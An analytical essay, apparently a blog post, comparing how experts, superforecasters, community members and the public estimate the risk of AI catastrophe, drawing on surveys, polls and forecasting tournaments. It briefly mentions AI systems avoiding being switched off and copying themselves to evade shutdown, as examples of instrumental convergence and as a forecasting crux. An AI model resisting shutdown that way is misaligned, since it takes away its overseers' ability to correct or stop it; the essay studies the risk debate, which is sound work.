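Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The study's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

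People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read that literature. The literature's terms are also part of the community's vocabulary, so knowing them partly reflects whom a person spends time with.

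The few safety researchers could produce much of the correlation by themselves. Suppose seven of 86 respondents were safety researchers, and they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the rest. Given how strongly they rejected the "overstated" statement, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference to everyone else's answers.

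A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and just as easily attribute alarm to not knowing enough about machine learning, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with its standard concepts. Neither correlation shows which group is right.

Field tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result still counts against the idea that sceptics are just missing a short explanation. Years of reading might change minds, but testing that would require measuring people's concern before they learned the arguments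 and again long afterward.

A similar pattern appears among the public. In a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of American adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The latter group may simply be the people who already follow news about AI's dangers.

### What the public says with and without a list

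The form of the question strongly affects the public's answers even when nobody is asked for a percentage. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about 17% of people picked AI or robots when they could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of such risks, asked without a list, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. Rethink Priorities compared these results with its own survey from the summer of 2024, which asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI.

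The list had a larger effect than the raw percentages suggest. Most people who wrote their own answers named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. So climate change did better without a list, at 58% against 38%, but AI did worse. AI made up roughly 3% of all the causes people wrote in and 8 or 9% of all those picked from the list.

Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so because it sounds silly, until a list shows them that it is an acceptable answer. A scale with small percentages can similarly show people that a low estimate is acceptable.

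Direct questions get much higher figures. In October 2025, more than half of the 1,770 Americans in another YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, according to Android Central. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth must have called both likely. Many respondents probably call things "somewhat likely" without much thought, though AI could conceivably destroy humanity without being smarter than people.

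| What people had to do | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI among their two most important issues | American voters, 2026 | 6% |
| Name AI as one of three likely causes of extinction, without a list | British adults, 2024 | 9% |
| Pick AI as a likely cause of extinction from a list | YouGov respondents, 2023 | 17% |
| Call extinction from AI likely | American voters, 2026 | 27% |
| Say they were concerned about AI ending the human race | American adults, 2024 | 36% |
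| Call it likely that AI will destroy humanity one day | American adults, 2025 | over 50% |

Some of this spread comes from the different countries and years, but much of it must come from the questions. Even asking about likelihood rather than concern, which sounds similar, can change how dangers rank. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 42% were concerned about it. Avoiding percentages removes rounding and the pull of a numerical scale, but answers still depend on how the question is asked.

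### How the community ranks the danger

Nobody seems to have asked rationalists and effective altruists the London question or the British one. The nearest match to YouGov's list is the 2014 census of LessWrong readers, in which respondents chose one type of global catastrophe from eight. Most respondents did not choose AI. According to *2014 Survey Results*, 20.6% chose a bioengineered pandemic, 16.2% chose unfriendly AI and 15.8% chose nuclear war.

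LessWrong's figure is close to YouGov's 17% for the public nine years later, but YouGov let people choose up to three causes. If half of the people who chose AI would have made it their only choice, the comparable public figure would be 8 or 9%, about half of LessWrong's. That would be a moderate gap, and the LessWrong answers are far too old to describe the community now.

Effective altruists have since moved toward AI. In their 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources various causes should receive, and they could give several causes the top rating. Some 35% called AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity. Highly engaged members rated AI risks higher than less engaged members did, and climate change and global poverty lower. People who gave AI risks a high priority tended to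 disagree that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts.

About a third of effective altruists put AI risks at the top of a list of the world's problems, while at most 12% of AI researchers named anything similar as their main worry about AI. The two questions are very different, but the contrast would disappear only if most of the effective altruists who chose AI risks meant something other than catastrophe.

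Effective altruists rank problems partly by how many people already work on them and whether more money would help. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% could therefore call it a top priority because so few people are working on it, while another person who puts it at 40% could prefer to fund vaccines because they think nothing can be done about AI.

A ranking of priorities can be a misleading guide to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Safety leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or disempowerment. Yet when the organisers asked where the field should direct more resources, they leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. It averaged −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), while preventing people from using AI to seize power scored +0.78. The question was about changes to current spending, and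 the field already spends a lot on misaligned AI, so anyone who saw only these scores might conclude that the attendees weren't very worried about it.

### Why the remaining gap has no comparable size

When nobody is asked for a number, the two groups still differ in which dangers they put first and in what they expect from the technology. Safety researchers are much less confident than other AI researchers that people could simply turn a dangerous system off, and more inclined to think that current methods lead to AGI. Number habits can't easily explain the differences in priorities or in expectations. The differences in expectations are better evidence of a real disagreement about AI, because how people rank dangers also depends on what else they care about.

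The 35% of effective altruists is about twelve times the 3% of AI researchers, but this is a ratio of head counts, while the gap in p(doom) is a ratio of probabilities. A head count depends on which dangers people consider worth mentioning.

Suppose everyone calls AI a serious danger once the probability they give to catastrophe passes the same threshold. If the threshold is just above 1%, all of the summit attendees and at most three-quarters of the researchers in the 2024 ESPAI would call it one, so the attendees' share would be at least 1.3 times the researchers'. If the threshold is 25%, about half of the attendees and a quarter of the researchers would, a ratio of about 2. The ratio between the shares changes with the threshold, even though people's beliefs and the 2.5 ratio between the medians stay the same.

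The groups may also use different thresholds for the same answer. People asked whether the risk is "overstated", for example, may compare their own view with what they have been hearing. An academic who often hears estimates of 25% and a safety researcher who often hears the danger dismissed could give opposite answers even if both put the risk at 10%.

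## How much of the gap is left when both groups answer the same questions?

Researchers can also compare people by asking everyone for a numerical estimate on the same question, with the same outcome, deadline and answer box. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this in the XPT in 2022, in a smaller project in 2023 and in its LEAP surveys since 2025. These studies mostly compare experts with superforecasters, and rationalists and effective altruists make up a different share of the experts in each, so each result depends on who counted as an expert.

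### Four months of argument in 2022

The XPT's 80 experts and 89 superforecasters first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so they paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and correct predictions of what other participants would say.

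Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Experts were also far more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruist meetup, but nobody seems to have published separate forecasts for people who had and hadn't, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the community. If the AI experts attended at the same 42% rate as experts in general, about 13 of the 32 had been to a meetup. If those 13 also gave the 13 highest forecasts of extinction from AI, the median of the other 19 would be the tenth-lowest of the 32 forecasts. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median, 0.49%, falls at roughly that rank.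 In this extreme case, the median for AI experts outside the community would be close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and almost all of the tournament's gap would be between the community and everyone else. If attendance made no difference, the gap would instead be between AI experts and generalists.

During the debate, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to 7.9. In logarithms, the scale on which distortions add up, the debate removed about a sixth of the gap.

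Both medians fell, and the gap in percentage points narrowed because the experts' median started higher and fell by more. The superforecasters did not move toward the experts. Half of the experts dropped out, so some of the fall in their median may also reflect who remained.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some participants blamed the setting. One thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. This participant also never got to know their team, which they described as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

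In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander explains that the organizers hoped experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce agreement. He suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Conversely, one participant who had been spending a lot of time on LessWrong had mostly forgotten that smart people could regard recent AI progress as hype, and wasn't prepared to argue with them.

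### Eight weeks on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested in April and May 2023 whether more engagement would bring the groups together. The 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

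This study came closer than any other to asking the community and outsiders the same question about AI catastrophe. Everyone used the same narrow definition of existential catastrophe. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern and questioned AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

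| AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried participants | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% | 27.9 | 53 |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% | 23.3 | 52 |

The ratio between the groups' median estimates fell by a third, but the ratio between their means hardly changed. The two groups' estimates still did not overlap at the end, when the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the worried participants was 2.4%.

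Little of the change came from the other side's arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had thought more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition, so this person's estimate of catastrophe fell more than their worry about AI did. The sixth gave no reason.

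We can learn very little about the two populations from the size of this gap, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed. The sceptics had already given estimates below 1%, and the worried participants were expected to give estimates above 10%, so a ratio smaller than ten was very unlikely. The study excluded people with estimates in between. It is useful for showing what happens to a large disagreement when the people involved agree on a definition and spend weeks on the question.

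If the sceptics had written 0.1% without much thought, or the worried group had repeated a figure they kept hearing, some of them should have noticed and changed their answer during dozens of hours of questions from people who found it absurd. Most ended close to where they began. People can still defend a careless number for eight weeks, particularly in front of opponents, but this result makes it harder to blame the gap on snap answers to an unfamiliar question.

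The groups also gave different reasons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Number habits can't easily explain this difference, but they may still affect which percentage someone gives. Someone who thinks the world usually changes slowly could reasonably say 0.1% or 3%.

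Participants and organisers also suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5. The sceptics mostly wanted evidence of lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking in practice before changing their estimates, while the worried group's best questions were about whether alignment research would succeed.

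Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for a good reason. It could also mean that estimates spread from person to person within a group, which would fit the anchoring explanation for high p(doom) figures.

### The next thousand years

The groups did not disagree about everything. The median sceptic put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%. "Powerful" here meant better than humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Superforecasters are therefore quite willing to give a high probability to an unprecedented event. (Agreement near 90% doesn't show that the groups use the bottom of the scale in the same way.)

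Asked when machines would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median total was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 167 on the earlier question.

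The sceptics put the risk over a thousand years at 30%, about 20 times the roughly 1.5% that their estimate of 0.12% by 2100 would imply at a constant hazard. Either they expected most of the risk to come later, or the wider set of outcomes made a large difference to their answer. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that they agreed with the worried group about the danger and merely expected it later.

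Both are probably true. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the sceptics' 1% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 would grow to about 12% over a thousand years. Counting mass death short of extinction therefore explains a good part of the difference between 1.5% and 30%. The rest must come from rising risk, a population that shrinks slowly, or a future in which people live miserably.

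For the worried group, the constant-hazard formula is wrong in the other direction. At a constant hazard, a 20% risk by 2100 would grow to about 94% over a thousand years, but the group answered 40%, even though the thousand-year question counted more outcomes. That fits their view that most of the danger comes before 2100.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact 30%. The survey split the bad outcomes into non-overlapping possibilities, and people tend to give each item on a list at least a few percent. A sceptic who wrote 6% for each of five outcomes would reach 30% without considering whether 30% was right. The worried participants had the same list, but their estimates had less room to rise. The format may therefore have produced some of the agreement by raising the sceptics' answers more. Even so, if the sceptics were merely reluctant to give large numbers for speculative disasters,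 their total would not have reached 30%. Their low figure for 2100 therefore reflects something about the date or the outcome.

### Who has been more accurate so far?

If one group were clearly better at forecasting, its estimates of extinction might deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checked forecasts on the 38 of 172 XPT questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Members of the public who answered the same questions were much less accurate, at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

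Neither group beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions favour both rules.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Three other questions were about how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

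Each of these results was between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the other group's. If the results were independent, all four together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very fast, so a factor of a few is fairer. Predicting a mathematics medal also isn't the same as predicting whether AI will kill anyone, since someone could have expected the medal and thought the system that won it harmless.

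The institute found no correlation between how accurate people were on these questions, whose answers can be checked, and how high they put the long-term risks. The tournament's sceptics and worriers were about equally accurate. This result therefore doesn't support the argument that the superforecasters' figure is right because the best forecasters see little to fear from AI, or the opposite argument that a higher figure is right because those who foresaw AI progress are more worried.

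Some forecasters with excellent records give high estimates. In 2022 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with ties to effective altruism, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A reader of the XPT announcement noticed that Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and Metaculus for strong results in a 2023 contest, and that both gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that so few examples prove little. Several of the worried participants in the 2023 project also had strong public records on short-range questions. People with practice in scored probabilities evidently give estimates as different as 0.1% and 25%, so a lack of such practice can't be the main reason people give high figures.

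### Guessing what others will say

The XPT offered bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of extinction and catastrophe, whatever the cause. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts of that risk to be higher than they were.

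This may be because they spend their time among people who share their view. Someone whose colleagues all say 20% may think 20% is an ordinary answer and be surprised that most participants wrote less than 3%. This fits the idea that talk of p(doom) gives people anchors, since a figure that seems normal is easier to write down.

But the result would also appear if everyone assumed that others thought as they did. In a tournament where most people gave low estimates, those with low estimates would predict the others well without any special insight, and those with high estimates would guess too high. At a meeting of AI safety leaders, the same habit would make the worried people seem better than the sceptics at predicting others' views. The finding is therefore better evidence of who took part than of whose estimate of extinction risk is right.

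Karger and colleagues prefer another explanation for the persistent disagreement. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result. In support, they point out that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, not for the next few years. This pattern is also evidence against a simple version of the number-habit explanation, because if these people wrote high numbers for everything, their short-range forecasts should have been extreme too. It doesn't rule out a habit that affects only tiny probabilities, because the most uncertain and unusual events in the tournament were also the most distant.

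### The 2026 panel

LEAP asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which suggests they took the work fairly seriously.

Between the XPT and the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose only slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%, although AI had repeatedly exceeded their expectations. The experts' median fell from 12% to 5%.

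The panel is not the XPT's group of AI experts, so the lower median doesn't show that experts became less worried. If the panel includes a smaller proportion of effective altruists, that alone could have lowered the median. We would expect such a drop if much of the 2022 gap was between the community and others, but we would need a breakdown of the answers by community membership to confirm this explanation.

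Different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't seem to explain the remaining gap in LEAP. The institute asked people to assume rapid progress by 2030, with systems that match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 5% to 10%. Under slow progress, it was 2%. According to Insider.gr, both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. If so, the superforecasters' estimate would be about 5%, still half the experts' figure.

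The Forecasting Research Institute got a very different result when it asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave a median of 70%, the experts 62% and the public 35%.

The superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups about serious accidents and attacks, but less pessimistic than the experts about catastrophe. They don't consider AI safe or give low probabilities to every AI risk. Their disagreement with the experts begins somewhere between 50 deaths and 800 million deaths. In their written explanations, some panel members expected a smaller disaster to provoke protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who accepts that reasoning would give this combination of answers.

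The public's 35% was half the superforecasters' figure, although ordinary people often give higher estimates of extinction than superforecasters do. People who aren't sure how to use the scale tend to stay near the middle of it, which raises their answers about very rare events and lowers their answers about likely ones. The public's estimates fit this pattern. They may also fit a simpler explanation, that most people have heard a lot about human extinction and not much about the power grid failures that many panel members mentioned.

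### The same words, different answers

Asking both groups the same question removes differences in wording, but people can still give different numbers for the same belief. Suppose two people think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and are equally confident that it won't happen. One has learned from years of forecasting to give very unlikely events a probability of 0.1%. The other thinks of 5% as a very low number. The survey would record a 50-fold difference even though the two agree, and a better definition of catastrophe wouldn't remove it.

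People can regard the same probability very differently. One sceptic in the 2023 project said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. Someone who heard only how these sceptics talked about AI might have put them in the worried group.

If some people give higher numbers for all rare disasters, their estimates for disasters other than AI should be high too. In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the same tendency for a catastrophe with no obvious connection to AI, among the third of participants who were most concerned about AI. It suggests that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes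 in general are more likely to become experts on them, while superforecasters who are too optimistic get corrected when their short-range forecasts fail.

One way to correct for a habit of giving high or low numbers is to compare AI's share of the total risk, which is still correct if a person's answers are all ten times too high. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, half of the 6% that experts in general gave for extinction from any cause. The superforecasters' 0.38% was 38% of their 1% total. The experts' estimate was therefore 7.9 times the superforecasters', but their share was only 1.3 times as large. For catastrophe, the experts' 12% was 60% of their 20% total, and the superforecasters' 2.13% was 24% of their 9% total, so the ratio falls from 5.6 to 2.5.

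These figures are rough because they divide one group median by another and use the total from all experts, not just the AI specialists. Shares also can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart they can be. Still, like the similar ratios for nuclear war and AI, the figures suggest that much of the 2022 disagreement wasn't specific to AI.

The calculation doesn't show whether the general difference comes from how people use numbers or from what they believe. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will give high estimates for pandemics, wars and AI. Some LEAP experts also argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. If so, estimates for AI and for other risks should rise and fall together.

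LEAP could support a better version of this calculation, because its members estimate both the risk from AI and the risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 as 10%, twice their figure for AI. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. The same calculation for superforecasters would show whether they attribute a smaller share of the risk to AI than the experts do or see less risk from every cause.

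The person-by-person version still relies on people reading both questions as intended, which even a careful survey doesn't guarantee. One early LEAP question asked members to predict other people's judgments instead of the outcome. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had described the answers.

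To separate beliefs from number habits, the institute could ask both groups about rare dangers whose frequency is known, such as dying in a plane crash or from a bee sting. If the worried participants overestimated these dangers by the same factor that separates them from the sceptics on AI, their use of small numbers would be the likely cause of the AI gap. If both groups estimated the known dangers fairly accurately and still differed 167-fold on existential catastrophe, number habits would be a much less likely explanation.
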